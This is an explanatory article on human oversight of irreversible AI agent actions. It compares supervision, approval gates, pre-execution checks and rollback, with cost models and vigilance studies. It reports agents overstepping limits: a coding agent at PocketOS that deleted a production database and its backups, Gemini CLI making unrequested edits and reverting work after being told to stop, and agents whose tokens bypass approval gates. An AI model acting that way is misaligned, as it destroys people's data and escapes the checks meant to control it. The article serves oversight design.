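# Human oversight of irreversible autonomous actions: supervision compared with approval gates

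## What supervision, approval gates, pre-execution checks and rollback are

Human oversight of an automated system is any arrangement that lets a person prevent, stop or correct what the system does. It matters most for irreversible actions, whose effects the people responsible cannot undo with the means and time they have. The two main forms of oversight for such actions are supervision and approval gates. Under supervision, the system acts without waiting for approval, while a person watches and can interrupt. Under an approval gate, the system cannot carry out the action until a person approves it. Pre-execution checks and rollback can supplement or replace these. A pre-execution check is an automatic test, by fixed rules or by a model, that can block an action before it runs or send it to a person. Rollback returns the affected system to a saved earlier state after the action.

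Engineers have debated the choice between supervision and approval gates for undersea vehicles, airliners and weapons, and it now arises daily with AI agents. An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools such as a shell, an email account or a database. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) uses the term only for systems that work through several steps and leave observable effects, such as a changed file or a sent message, and excludes models that only chat. Those effects come from tool calls, in which the model writes text that specifies an operation and its details, and ordinary software reads the text and runs the operation. The operation usually starts within a fraction of a second, but an approval gate delays it until a person approves it.

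### One deletion under four designs

Suppose a company tells an agent to tidy its cloud storage. The agent lists the company's volumes, which are virtual disks rented from a cloud provider. One volume has an uninformative name but holds live customer data. The agent wrongly concludes that this volume is a leftover and writes a call to delete it.

Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* reproduces a real call of this kind to the hosting company Railway. The call is a single web request containing a token that proves the sender has access, the name of the operation (volumeDelete) and the identifier of the volume. Nothing in the request shows whether the volume is a scratch disk or the disk a business runs on. Until late April 2026, Railway's servers carried out such requests immediately and offered no undo.

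Under supervision, the call goes out as soon as the agent writes it. The engineer on duty may have a good view of the work. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025), for example, describes a Microsoft research prototype in which the user follows each step live, sees an animated preview of what the agent is about to do in a web browser, and can pause the agent at any time. The deletion goes ahead unless the engineer stops it before the point of no return, after which stopping the system no longer prevents the irreversible effect. For an instant deletion, that point is the call itself, so the engineer has at most the length of a preview to stop it.

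Having a stop button is a weak test of supervision. The University of York's guidance on human control of AI holds that people can override a system only where they have the time, knowledge and skills to do so. An engineer who sees an unfamiliar volume name flash past lacks the time and probably the knowledge. RAPS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a textbook chapter from a professional society for regulatory affairs, separates "supervisory control", where the user can step in when required, from "no control", where the system acts on its own and the user cannot intervene in time. The same engineer could have supervisory control at one moment and no control later that afternoon, depending on which tool the agent calls. Supervision is more useful when harm accumulates over many actions, because someone who sees the first volume vanish can still save the next nine.

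An approval gate holds the call until a person approves it. The engineer sees a request to delete the volume and answers yes or no. The system sets no deadline, and if nobody responds, the volume is kept and the cleanup stalls. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists three things an agent must be able to do: pause before a consequential action, give a person structured information, and resume only after an explicit, recorded decision. Amazon's Bedrock Agents, one of the platforms the document covers, offers both a yes-or-no confirmation step and a mode that returns control to the operator, who can change the details of the action before it runs. In that mode, the engineer could copy the volume first or choose a different one.

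An approval gate can be ineffective because of where it is placed or what its requests contain. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that oversight needs an enforcement point that can stop a call, which a consent screen at the start of the work does not provide. An engineer who clicked "allow this agent to manage storage" in the morning has not approved deleting this particular volume, and an agent with a token that works directly on the provider's servers can delete it without passing the gate. The paper also argues that the question "allow this action?" does not show people what authority they are lending. If a prompt gives only the volume's identifier, a string of letters and digits, the engineer cannot tell from it what the volume holds.

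In a pre-execution check, software rather than a person reviews an action before it runs. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, describe a common three-step arrangement: deny rules block certain actions unconditionally, allow rules then let low-risk actions through, and whatever remains goes to a human. They call the whole sequence an approval gate, but only the last step needs a person's answer; the first two are pre-execution checks. In the storage example, a deny rule might block the deletion of any volume attached to a running service within milliseconds, without involving a person. An allow rule might permit the deletion of anything labelled "temporary". If somebody once put that label on the customer volume, the deletion would go through just as fast, and no person would see it.

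Rules can also leave the doubtful cases to a model. In Magentic-UI, the developer marks each type of action in advance as always, maybe or never irreversible. Uploading a file always needs the user's approval, and scrolling a page never does. The effects of clicking a button vary, so a second language model judges whether each proposed click needs approval. Mozannar and colleagues thus combine three of the four designs: a live view with a pause button, a check, and a gate for the actions the check flags. Most real systems combine designs this way, which makes it harder to attribute a good or bad outcome to any one of them.

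Rollback starts after the deletion, when customers begin to complain, and what the engineer can do by then depends on earlier preparations. According to AWS's help page *How do I restore my deleted Amazon EBS volume or snapshot?*, customers of Amazon's cloud business cannot restore a deleted volume but can build a new one from a snapshot, if one exists. A snapshot is a copy of the volume at one moment, so one taken at midnight lacks every order placed since. AWS's *Recycle Bin adds support for Amazon EBS Volumes* (2025) later announced that customers can opt in to a retention period, during which they can recover the deleted volume itself with no loss of data. If nobody recovers the volume before that period ends, AWS deletes it permanently.

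### What silence means

An approval gate and a veto window can look identical on a screen, with a notice that the agent wants to delete a volume and a button to refuse. They differ in what happens if nobody responds. An approval gate leaves the volume in place. A veto window is a set delay in which a person can cancel an action that otherwise goes ahead, so the volume is deleted when the delay runs out. A gate set to proceed after an hour without an answer is therefore a one-hour veto window, even if the software labels it a gate.

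When a user deletes a project in Railway's dashboard, the user has 48 hours to cancel before Railway destroys the data. Abdelwahab reports that the company has since extended this delay to deletions made through its API. Such a "soft delete" combines rollback with a veto window. Bringing back the project is a rollback, because it has already disappeared from its usual place. The stored data still exist, so for them the 48 hours are a veto window, after which they are destroyed if nobody intervenes. In *Need to restore a deleted project with production data*, a thread on Railway's support forum, a customer asked for the return of a client's shop database with about 88 products and its order history. An employee answered that the project could not be recovered. During the 48 hours, it could have been restored through a menu entry in the dashboard or a link that Railway emails to the account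 owner, but nobody had used either in time.

The length of a veto window is therefore a poor guide to how much protection it gives. A 48-hour window that opens on Friday evening closes on Sunday evening, and the account owner who receives the email may not be the person who started the agent. For a cleanup job, an approval gate is clearly the better default, because if nobody responds, the business only pays for a few more days of disk storage, whereas with a veto window it can lose its records. The choice is harder when waiting also does damage.

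### The 1978 scale of automation

The distinction between waiting for approval and allowing a veto goes back at least to Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report on operating underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance. Their scale has ten levels, running from full human control to full computer control. FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the American aviation regulator's human factors design standard, gives a later wording. At level 1 the system offers no help. At levels 2 to 4 it offers options, first a complete set, then a short list, then a single suggestion, and the human does the rest. The levels that matter here come next:

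- At level 5 the system carries out an action once the user approves it. This is the approval gate.
- At level 6 the system gives the user a limited time to veto and then acts. This is the veto window.
- At level 7 the system acts and then informs the user.

At level 8 the system reports to the user only on request, at level 9 only if it judges a report necessary, and at level 10 it acts with no human intervention.

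Supervision can fall at more than one level of the scale. An engineer who watches a live feed of completed actions is at level 7. If the feed also previews each action long enough for the engineer to react, the arrangement is an informal level 6. Pre-execution checks and rollback have no level of their own, because the scale ranks how a human and a computer share a decision. A pre-execution check moves single actions between levels, letting one run at level 7 and sending the next back to level 5. Rollback concerns what can still be done after an action, but it depends on the engineer being informed, as at level 7, because someone has to know that a volume is gone before they can restore it.

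For tasks with greater uncertainty and risk, the FAA recommends that automation do no more than suggest a preferred action. This is level 4, one step more cautious than an approval gate. In the storage example, the agent would report that a volume looks unused, and the engineer would have to delete it manually. Because the engineer has to find the volume first, they may notice what is on it.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) places approval differently from the 1978 scale. It names five levels of autonomy after the user's role at each. The "approver" is fourth, just below the "observer", who can only read activity logs and press an emergency off switch. Approval ranks as high autonomy here because the agent asks the user only when it fails, meets a high-risk step or reaches a condition the user set in advance. On the 1978 scale, this agent would mostly work at level 7 or above and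 occasionally drop to level 5. How much protection this gives depends on whether the agent recognises a high-risk step, which the agent in the storage example did not do when it mistook the customer volume for rubbish.

Other fields have their own names for approval gates and supervision. Pilots and aviation researchers call them management by consent and management by exception. In *Automation management strategies*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, consent means that the automation cannot act until the pilot explicitly agrees, and exception means that it can start actions on its own. Military writers speak of a human in the loop or on the loop. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) defines in-the-loop weapons as robots that can select targets and deliver force only with a human command. On-the-loop weapons can do so under the oversight of an operator who can override them, and out-of-the-loop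 weapons can do so without any human input. Human Rights Watch classes some on-the-loop weapons as fully autonomous because the supervision is too limited to make a practical difference.

DiNapoli (2026) observes in *The End of the Loop* that "human in the loop" generally conveys only some degree of direct human involvement. In Magentic-UI, the label covers both the pause button and the approvals. Readers of a product description that promises a human in the loop therefore can't tell whether the customer volume will still exist if nobody answers.

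### Why the same action can be reversible or not

Whether a deletion is irreversible depends on the available backups and the user's permissions as well as the command. An engineer can recover everything if a recycle bin is switched on, most of it if there is only last night's snapshot, and nothing if there is neither. AWS's *Recover deleted volumes from the Recycle Bin* (2026) notes that by default users have no permission to work with volumes in the bin, so a deletion can be reversible for the company's administrator and irreversible for the engineer on duty at night. The outcome can also differ between customers of the same provider. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee told a customer who had lost a volume on 13 April that a deletion through the programming interface was immediate and permanent. Later that month, Railway recovered the database that an agent had deleted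 at the software company PocketOS, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data back* (2026).

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts agent actions into five reversibility classes and states three conditions for exact restoration. Somebody must have recorded the earlier state in full. The person or agent responsible must already be able to write that state back without another person's help. And no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. A detailed log can satisfy only the first condition. The third makes sent messages a hard case, because the sender can delete an email from the server, but a recipient who has read it still knows what it contained.

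An effect is restorable if those responsible can put things back exactly as they were. It is compensable if they can only offset it with a second action, such as a refund or a correction, and irreversible if they can do neither. Zhai and colleagues give cancelling a ticket for a fee as an example of compensation, and deleting unique data without a backup as an example of an irreversible action. They count an action as irreversible even when compensation exists if its cost is prohibitive, so the boundary depends partly on budget. They also distinguish between an agent's own memory and the world outside. Software can always roll an agent's record of its work back to an earlier step, but doing so doesn't restore a deleted volume or recall an email.

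One deletion can have effects of all three sorts. Suppose the engineer restores the customer volume from the recycle bin after two hours. All the data are back. Customers who paid for something the company then failed to deliver can get refunds. Those who went to a competitor that afternoon may not return. Restoring can also do damage. Waghmare and Sufi point out that putting back a saved file may erase a colleague's later work. For such reasons, *Task-State Governance* (2026), a design for agents that operate graphical interfaces, forbids showing an undo option that cannot really undo the action. A person who believes in a false undo option may approve actions too easily. Before a rollback, the design's dialog previews which steps the system would restore and marks the effects it cannot automatically compensate for.

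Human weaknesses affect each design differently. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) lists automation bias (the tendency to accept what an automated system does or proposes without enough checking), complacency, fatigue from tedious oversight and overload from the volume of agents' output. At an approval gate, these weaknesses lead people to approve unsafe actions. The specific hazard at gates is approval fatigue, the decline in attention when requests are many and nearly all are harmless. Under supervision, the same weaknesses lead people to interrupt too late or not at all. Checks and rollback require less attention at the moment of action but more preparation beforehand.

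| Design | When it acts | What it needs from a person | How it typically fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervision | While the system works, up to the point of no return | Steady attention, an understanding of what is going wrong, and time to interrupt | The person notices too late, or the action finishes before anyone can react |
| Approval gate | Before the action, for as long as the answer takes | An informed yes or no to each request | Approval fatigue or automation bias produces an unsafe approval; the agent reaches the tool by a route without a gate |
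| Pre-execution check | Before the action, usually within moments | Good rules or a good model chosen in advance, and an answer to any case the check passes on | A harmful action fits an allow rule or misleads the model; harmless actions run into a block and users lose patience |
| Rollback | After the action, while a saved state exists | Somebody who notices the damage, has permission to restore, and acts before the copy expires | No copy exists or the copy is too old; effects outside the system remain; restoring erases later work |

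## The theory of when to watch and when to ask first

Supervision can prevent an irreversible action only if the person watching is fast enough. They have to notice that something is wrong, decide to intervene and make the system stop, all before the point of no return:

time to notice + time to decide + time to stop < time to the point of no return

When the left side is larger, watching gives no protection against that action, however attentive the watcher is. When it is smaller, supervision can work, and the choice between it and an approval gate depends on how much harm each prevents and the burden each imposes.

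### Whether a person can stop the action in time

Crane, the founder of PocketOS, wrote that a coding agent deleted the company's production database and its volume-level backups with a single call, in nine seconds. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) gives a rough idea of how long the decision alone takes. People who had to allow or deny all 18 actions of a simulated assistant took an average of 142.1 seconds in total, or just under eight seconds per action. They had a plain description of each action and knew that a decision was due. At that speed, an engineer watching the PocketOS agent would have had about one second left to pick the call out of a stream of others and stop it, even if all nine seconds were usable. The engineer probably would not have had even that long, because Railway then ran such calls on arrival.

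Training and a clear alarm help people respond quickly, but only to a limited extent. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, notes that airline pilots are supposed to begin an avoidance manoeuvre within five seconds of a climb instruction from their collision-avoidance system. Those pilots know in advance what the alarm means and what to do about it, while an engineer watching an agent knows neither.

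People can take far longer to notice a problem than to decide what to do about it. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (2026) examines public reports of incidents with coding agents. In 30 episodes, nobody noticed the problem before the action began. Nine people noticed during the action, five afterwards but before further effects, and 16 only once there was damage. These numbers probably make watching look worse than it is, because people rarely post about a mistake they caught in time. Stopping an agent can also go wrong. When Google's Gemini CLI began making edits nobody had asked for, one user typed "STOP". The agent stopped editing, then ran a command to revert its changes without checking whether the user had unsaved work. The time needed to stop a system therefore includes everything until it can do no more damage, which may be well after the user tells it to stop.

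Designers can also change the other side of the inequality by delaying the point of no return. Abdelwahab recommends putting that point as far as possible from a single click, and Railway's 48-hour delay moves it from seconds to two days. If nobody can delay it and people are too slow to intervene, supervision is no longer an option, and the remaining choices are an approval gate, a pre-execution check, or not giving the agent the tool.

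### What waiting is worth

In the 1970s, economists worked out the value of waiting before making an irreversible choice. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in a separate paper the same year, considered whether to develop wild land while its future value in the wild state is still unknown. An owner who preserves the land can still develop it later if it turns out to be worth little in its wild state, but an owner who develops it cannot restore it if it turns out to have been valuable. Preservation therefore deserves a premium that an ordinary comparison of average benefits leaves out. This premium is called quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of information gained by delaying a commitment to an irreversible action.

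A small example shows the size it can have. An action gains 10 with probability 0.9 and loses 50 with probability 0.1. Acting now is worth

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4

Since 4 is more than nothing, someone who compares acting now with never acting will act. Now suppose that for a cost of 1 they can find out the truth first. They go ahead in the good cases and hold back in the bad ones, which is worth

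0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8

Asking first doubles the value of the decision, and it would be worthwhile as long as it subtracted less than 5. This depends on the loss being permanent. If a backup cuts the loss from 50 to 2, acting now is worth 8.8, and asking first, which subtracts 1, lowers the value to 8.

The value of 8 also assumes that the reviewer is always right. If the reviewer stops only 60% of the bad actions and wrongly refuses 6% of the good ones, the value of asking falls to about 5.5. That is still higher than 4, but the advantage is nearly two thirds smaller.

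An approval gate differs from the land problem because waiting does not by itself bring new information. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time, whether or not anyone developed the land. By contrast, a request to delete an unfamiliar volume is no clearer after a night in the queue unless someone opens the volume and looks. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, also showed that, for an all-or-nothing choice, the option value cannot exceed the value of the information in the decision as a whole. A reviewer who has no information beyond what the agent had therefore adds only delay.

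According to *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, the case for holding back from irreversible actions applies more widely than economists had generally recognised, but fails for a decision-maker who is very unwilling to trade benefits in one period for benefits in another.

### When a gate pays for itself

An agent may take thousands of actions, nearly all of them harmless, and each request for approval takes someone's time. In *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000) proposed a way to decide whether a human or a machine should detect failures. They weighed the misses and false alarms of each by their consequences and by how likely a failure is. The same reasoning applies to choosing between supervision and approval gates.

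Let p be the probability that an action is harmful and L the loss if it goes through. Under supervision, the watcher stops a share s of the harmful actions, so the expected loss per action is p(1 − s)L. At a gate, the approver catches a share c of them, which brings the expected loss to p(1 − c)L. The gate has two further costs. Every review costs k, and the approver wrongly refuses a share f of the harmless actions, each at a cost of B. Subtracting one total from the other, the gate is the cheaper design if

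pL(c − s) > k + (1 − p)fB

On the left is the harm that the gate prevents and supervision does not. On the right is the price of asking.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | Probability that an action is harmful | 0.001 | Assumed |
| s | Share of harmful actions that a watcher stops | 0.15 | Assumed |
| c | Share of harmful actions that an approver refuses | 0.60 | Yan: people refused 59.6% of overreach |
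| k | Cost of one review | $0.50 | Assumed |
| f | Share of harmless actions that an approver refuses | 0.06 | Yan: 94.1% of required actions went through |
| B | Cost of one wrong refusal | $2 | Assumed |

With these values, the right side is 0.50 + 0.999 × 0.06 × 2, or about $0.62, and the left side is 0.001 × 0.45 × L. They are equal when L is $1,378, so the gate is worth its cost for actions that could lose more than about $1,400. For an action that could lose $100,000, the expected cost is $85 with supervision and about $41 with the gate, including the review. For an action that could lose $200, it is $0.17 with supervision and $0.70 with the gate.

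Four of the six values are assumptions, and s is the least certain. *The Law of Stop* (2026) reports some kind of stop in 32% of 120 incidents involving agentic systems. Those systems had already become harmful enough to enter an incident database, so 32% is not the share of harmful actions that a watcher prevents. The review cost of $0.50 is somewhat generous. Eight seconds of work by a person paid $60 an hour costs 13 cents, while $0.50 buys half a minute, which leaves the reviewer some time to switch from other work and back. The two measured values come from 34 people in a simulation where 7 of the 18 actions were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for. That is a very different task from reviewing actions when only one in a thousand is harmful.

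It is therefore more useful to see how the break-even loss moves than to remember the $1,400.

| Change to the example | Break-even loss |
|---|---|
| None | $1,380 |
| A review costs $0.13 | $560 |
| The action is instant and the watcher stops nothing (s = 0) | $1,030 |
| The harm builds slowly and the watcher stops half (s = 0.50) | $6,200 |
| The approver is tired and refuses only 30% (c = 0.30) | $4,130 |
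| One action in 10,000 is harmful (p = 0.0001) | $13,800 |
| Harm is that rare and the approver is that tired | $41,300 |

If the watcher stops as many harmful actions as the approver would, the gate is never worth its cost, however large the loss. The formula also leaves out the cost of watching, which makes supervision look better than it is. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), most developers found supervising agents demanding even when their workload fell. If watching costs $0.25 per action, the break-even loss drops to about $820.

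The choice of which actions to gate matters more than any of these adjustments. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, one of which is harmful, and the harmful one is always among 20 deletions and payments that a simple rule can pick out. The harm rate among those 20 is one in 20 instead of one in 1,000, and the break-even loss for gating them is $27. The reviewer answers 20 requests, and the other 980 actions run without waiting for approval. *From Delegation to Action Approval* recommends matching permissions to risk in this way. But if the rule mistakes a harmful action for a routine one, only the watcher can stop it.

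The comparison also treats actions one at a time, although an agent that misreads a folder early on may base its next 50 steps on the mistake. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) offers a rival cost model that accounts for errors spreading in this way. It compares the cost of reviewing an action with the expected harm from skipping the review, and that harm can grow with the share of actions nobody reviews. If errors do not spread, the best policy is to review everything or nothing, depending on whether the review cost or the expected harm is larger. If they do spread, the best policy can be to review some actions even when a review costs more than the harm from a single action. In an illustrative case where the harm is a third of the review cost, the best policy is to review about a fifth of the actions. The model leaves out reviewers' mistakes, which are much of the difficulty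 with approval gates.

### How rollback changes the comparison

A good backup makes L smaller. Suppose that losing a database costs $20,000, and that restoring it from a copy costs $200 in work and lost time. If the restore succeeds 95% of the time, the expected loss from a wrong deletion is

0.05 × $20,000 + 0.95 × $200 = $1,190

That is below the break-even loss in the example, so supervision is now a better choice than requiring approval. If the restore succeeds only 90% of the time, the expected loss is $2,180 and the approval gate is better again. The two options break even at a success rate of about 94%. For a database worth $1 million, the restore would have to succeed about 99.9% of the time to justify removing the gate, and few companies have tested their backups to that standard.

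The recovery success rate that matters is the one after an agent has done damage, which may be much lower than in a routine drill. The PocketOS call deleted the volume and also made the backups look unavailable because, as Abdelwahab explains, the old API passed the deletion on to them. A backup that the same token can delete does little to reduce L, while keeping one in an account the agent cannot reach reduces it much more.

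Delaying a deletion also raises s. In *Losing and Reclaiming Control*, 21 of the 30 people noticed only after the action was over. All 21 would have been too late to stop an instant deletion, but some would have saved the data if the deletion had been delayed by 48 hours. If the delay raises s from 0.15 to 0.60, the gate is no longer worth using, however large the loss. This assumes that someone looks at the system within the 48 hours and understands what is missing, which is more likely for a shop's live database than for an archive that people open once a year.

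For effects that rollback cannot reach, such as an email already read, L stays where it was and the gate keeps its advantage.

### Tired approvers and shared mistakes

So far c has been a fixed number. In practice, approval fatigue lowers it, according to *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), and time pressure can too, according to *Agent-Native Applications* (2026). *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* adds that automation leaves people least prepared for rare events, and that overseeing erodes the skills it requires. If so, c is lowest where p is smallest, and the last row of the table of break-even losses is closer to ordinary agent work than the first.

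A request for approval thus has a cost that k does not include. Suppose a company adds prompts for trivial actions, and the approver, now busier and more bored, catches 50% of harmful actions instead of 60%. The expected loss rises by $10 for each action that could lose $100,000. The company also spends time on the trivial requests and gains almost nothing in return.

If the watcher and the approver make unrelated mistakes, combining supervision with a gate should catch 66% of harmful actions in the example, compared with 60% for the gate alone. *From Delegation to Action Approval* gives a reason to expect a smaller gain, because developers who watch an agent's output and interrupt when needed review its approval requests less closely. They may count on catching problems later, or confident people may be more likely to do both. Either way, s and c are not independent, and adding a live view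 may lower the catch rate at the gate.

The value of a second approver also depends on how correlated the two approvers' errors are. If each misses 40% of harmful actions and their errors are independent, both will miss 16%, so the pair catches 84%. If they always miss the same ones, the pair catches 60%, no more than one person alone. With a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, the pair catches 72%. At $0.50 a review, and ignoring the extra wrong refusals, the second approver is worth the cost when a harmful action would lose more than about $2,100 if errors are independent, or $4,200 if their correlation is 0.5.

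Two approvers can easily make correlated errors because both read the same request with the same meaningless volume name, and the second often knows that the first said yes. A company can make their errors less alike by giving them different evidence, such as showing one the request and the other the contents of the volume. A formula can't determine how often people share mistakes, but experiments with pairs of operators can measure it.

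### When waiting does the irreversible harm

The argument so far assumes that little happens while the system waits, which is true of a storage cleanup but not of an aircraft on a collision course. The OECD observes that the costs of an investment can be irreversible as well as its benefits, as when an owner sinks money into a fishing fleet that has no other use. The premium for waiting must then be weighed against the risk of holding back, which can also close off options permanently.

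The expected cost of delay belongs on the right side of the formula, with the other costs of asking. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) models this delay in more detail. The value of a decision is its expected quality minus a waiting cost, which grows until some deadline. The model averages this value over the times at which the person might answer, including the chance that the answer comes too late. Even if a person makes far better decisions than the machine, asking them may be the wrong choice if their answer usually arrives after the deadline.

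The researchers arrived at this model after simpler rules failed in their own office. At the University of Southern California, software agents named Friday rescheduled meetings and ordered lunch for a group of researchers. In early tests, an agent that had learned to leave a decision to its user would wait indefinitely for an answer, while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The team added a five-minute limit, after which the agent decided for itself. One agent reached the limit and wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting. Another delayed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

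A planned sequence worked better. The agent could ask its user, delay the decision with a minor step such as moving the meeting by 15 minutes, ask again, and decide alone only if it had to. The revised system ran around the clock for months. The storage agent can similarly detach a volume and leave the data intact while it waits for an answer. Where possible, delaying the decision this way is a better design than either default.

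Approval gates are mostly unsuitable for collision avoidance. The system Inagaki describes only advises the pilots, who fly the manoeuvre themselves and may disregard the advice if they are certain it is wrong. If the system could fly the manoeuvre but had to wait for approval, a correct warning would still end in a crash when the crew was too distracted to respond. Inagaki also discusses the Boeing 757 that crashed near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. Its pilots applied full thrust as soon as the ground-proximity alarm sounded, but they had forgotten that the speed brakes were still out. Inagaki thinks a mechanism that retracted the brakes automatically could have avoided the crash. A pilot is unlikely to want full thrust and speed brakes together, so requiring approval before retracting them would not have made the flight safer.

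Missile defence is harder because both mistakes are irreversible. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a radar track is hostile with probability 0.9, and that hitting a friendly aircraft and letting a missile through are each a loss of 100. The operator always judges correctly but answers in time in only half of cases. If the system fires at once, the expected loss is 10. If it waits for approval, a missile gets through whenever the operator is too slow, and the expected loss is 45. With a veto window, in which the system fires unless the operator cancels, the expected loss is 5.

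If the track is instead hostile with probability 0.1, the expected loss is 45 with the veto window and 5 with the approval gate. With equal losses and equally slow operators, an operator's silence should result in whichever outcome is more likely to be right. If one mistake is much worse than the other, the system should avoid that mistake when the operator doesn't respond.

The weak point of this argument is the 0.9 estimate, which usually comes from the same machine that would fire. If the machine overrates the threat, the veto window is the wrong default, and the operator has only seconds to notice the error. The case for automatic action based on speed is therefore only as strong as the evidence that the system identifies its targets correctly. Inagaki argues more generally that qualitative discussion cannot settle who should have final authority, and that designers need models, simulations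 and experiments for the particular task.

### Checking to save time

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, also ask when a person should look at an agent's work, but they count only the person's time. They based their model on watching eight people use commercial agents. When a result looked wrong, the users typically searched from the beginning, step by step, for the first error, corrected it, and waited while the agent redid everything after that point. Confirming more often shortens the search and leaves less work to redo, but it takes up time when the work is fine. The model takes the agent's accuracy at each step and the time each activity needs, then works backwards from the end of the task to find the confirmation points that minimize the expected total time.

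In a test of the model, 48 people supervised simulated agents doing online shopping, image editing and a cooking game. The tasks had 8 to 16 steps, and the agents were between 87.5% and 93% accurate per step. Tasks took an average of 264.7 seconds when people checked only at the end and 228.9 seconds with confirmation points where the model put them, a saving of 13.54%. Of the 48 people, 39 preferred having the confirmation points. The saving was about 29% for early errors and 2% for errors in the middle, but for late errors the extra checks made the task 4.5% longer.

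For reversible work this is a good result. For irreversible actions the model can place the check too late, because each confirmation comes after the steps it covers and errors are corrected by redoing those steps. In a five-step example from Zhou and colleagues, the user verifies step 3 and the agent then runs steps 4 and 5 before the next check. If step 5 deletes a volume, the user confirms the deletion after the data are gone. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes asking at that stage as "notification rather than control".

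The finding on late errors supports the same conclusion. Agents often pay, send, publish or delete near the end of a job, where extra checks saved no time. A comparison based on harm would put a gate there. As agents improve, it would also keep the gate for longer than Zhou and colleagues' model, in which higher accuracy means fewer confirmations. In the cost comparison, an action that could lose $1 million justifies a gate until fewer than about one in 725,000 such actions is harmful, provided that the approver still catches 60% of the harmful ones. An approver who sees so few bad requests will not catch 60%, so the gate stops being worthwhile well before harm becomes that rare.

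Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they account only for time. They suggest that future versions could also include money and risk, and could require a checkpoint for high-stakes actions however accurate the agent seems. Some of their participants wanted something similar. One preferred frequent checks for an elaborate job such as planning a trip, and a single check at the end for adding groceries to a cart.

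## Experiments with pilots, controllers and drivers

The comparison between supervision and approval gates depends on what share of harmful actions a watcher stops and what share an approver refuses. Since the 1940s, psychologists have measured how well people keep watch, and by the late 1990s aviation researchers were also testing how well pilots give or refuse consent. Nearly all of these experiments took place in laboratories or simulators, where researchers decide when the automation fails and can count every failure that a person misses.

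### Watching for faults

Norman Mackworth, a psychologist at Cambridge, wanted to know why British radar operators on long patrols missed submarines. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), he described a simple version of their job. People watched a pointer move round a blank dial in equal steps, one per second. They had to press a key whenever the pointer jumped twice the usual distance, which happened about 12 times in each half hour. In a two-hour session, they missed roughly one jump in six during the first half hour and more than one in four after that.

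Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement, and it also occurs in drivers. On a simulated 40-minute drive with partial automation, people watching for hazards detected fewer as the drive went on. They did worse when they had more places to watch or more events to judge. They also found the task stressful and demanding, even though the car was doing the driving.

*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes an experiment in which people, unlike Mackworth's watchers, had a machine to rely on. The 24 adults kept a moving target centred with a joystick and managed an aircraft's fuel by hand, while software monitored four gauges for them. The gauges malfunctioned 16 times in every ten-minute block. Whenever the software missed a malfunction, the person had ten seconds to spot the misplaced pointer and press a key.

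For some people, the software consistently caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions in each block, and for others it consistently caught 9. For the rest, it switched between those two levels every ten minutes. Everyone knew that the software could miss malfunctions and that they had to supervise it. After the fourth block, people with the changeable software were catching more than 80% of its misses. People with the steady software still caught few, with no significant difference between those whose software missed two malfunctions per block and those whose software missed seven. The researchers switched the software off for the last 20 minutes. People who were used to steady software then improved, but they never caught up with the others.

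These people seem to have become complacent more because the automation was predictable than because it was good. This is a problem for supervision, because buyers of automation want steady performance. The groups were small, though, and software that misses one malfunction in eight is much worse than anything a company would leave running with one person watching. The researchers thought complacency could be a problem even at reliabilities between 99% and 100%, but they did not test any that high.

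*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) describes a fuller version with 40 people and four half-hour sessions, in which the difference emerged after about 20 minutes. When people had only the gauges to watch, without the joystick and fuel tasks, they detected the software's misses very efficiently, whether its reliability was steady or not. An engineer who supervises an agent while answering email is like the people with three tasks, so giving someone the single job of watching should help.

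Mackworth's watchers also had only one job, and they still got worse, perhaps partly because they worked for two hours at a stretch. The 1992 experiment also differed in that a faulty gauge stayed wrong for ten seconds, so a watcher who glanced away could still catch it. Mackworth's double jump, like an instant deletion, was over too quickly for that.

Another experiment in the 1992 report gives a rough measure of how much people notice when they watch only lightly. Software took over one of the three tasks and was programmed to perform it badly at times. When asked afterwards, people reported 50% of these deviations in the joystick task, 40% in the gauge task and 25% in the fuel task. All three are above the 15% that the cost example assumed for a watcher. But these people only had to remember the deviations, while a watcher has to notice an irreversible action in time to stop it.

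### How quickly drivers take over

Some automated cars let the driver read or watch a film until the system meets a situation it cannot handle. The car then sounds an alert, and the driver has a limited time to take control. Researchers call this limit the time budget. The takeover time is how long the driver takes to start steering or braking after the alert. Because drivers rely mostly on the alert to notice the problem, takeover times mainly measure how long they need to understand the situation and act.

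Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies with a total of 4,556 participants. The studies reported 520 average takeover times, which ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and had an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. The longest average came from an experiment in which drivers had a 60-second countdown and no reason to hurry. The researchers compared pairs of conditions within the same study to estimate how much single factors affected takeover time.

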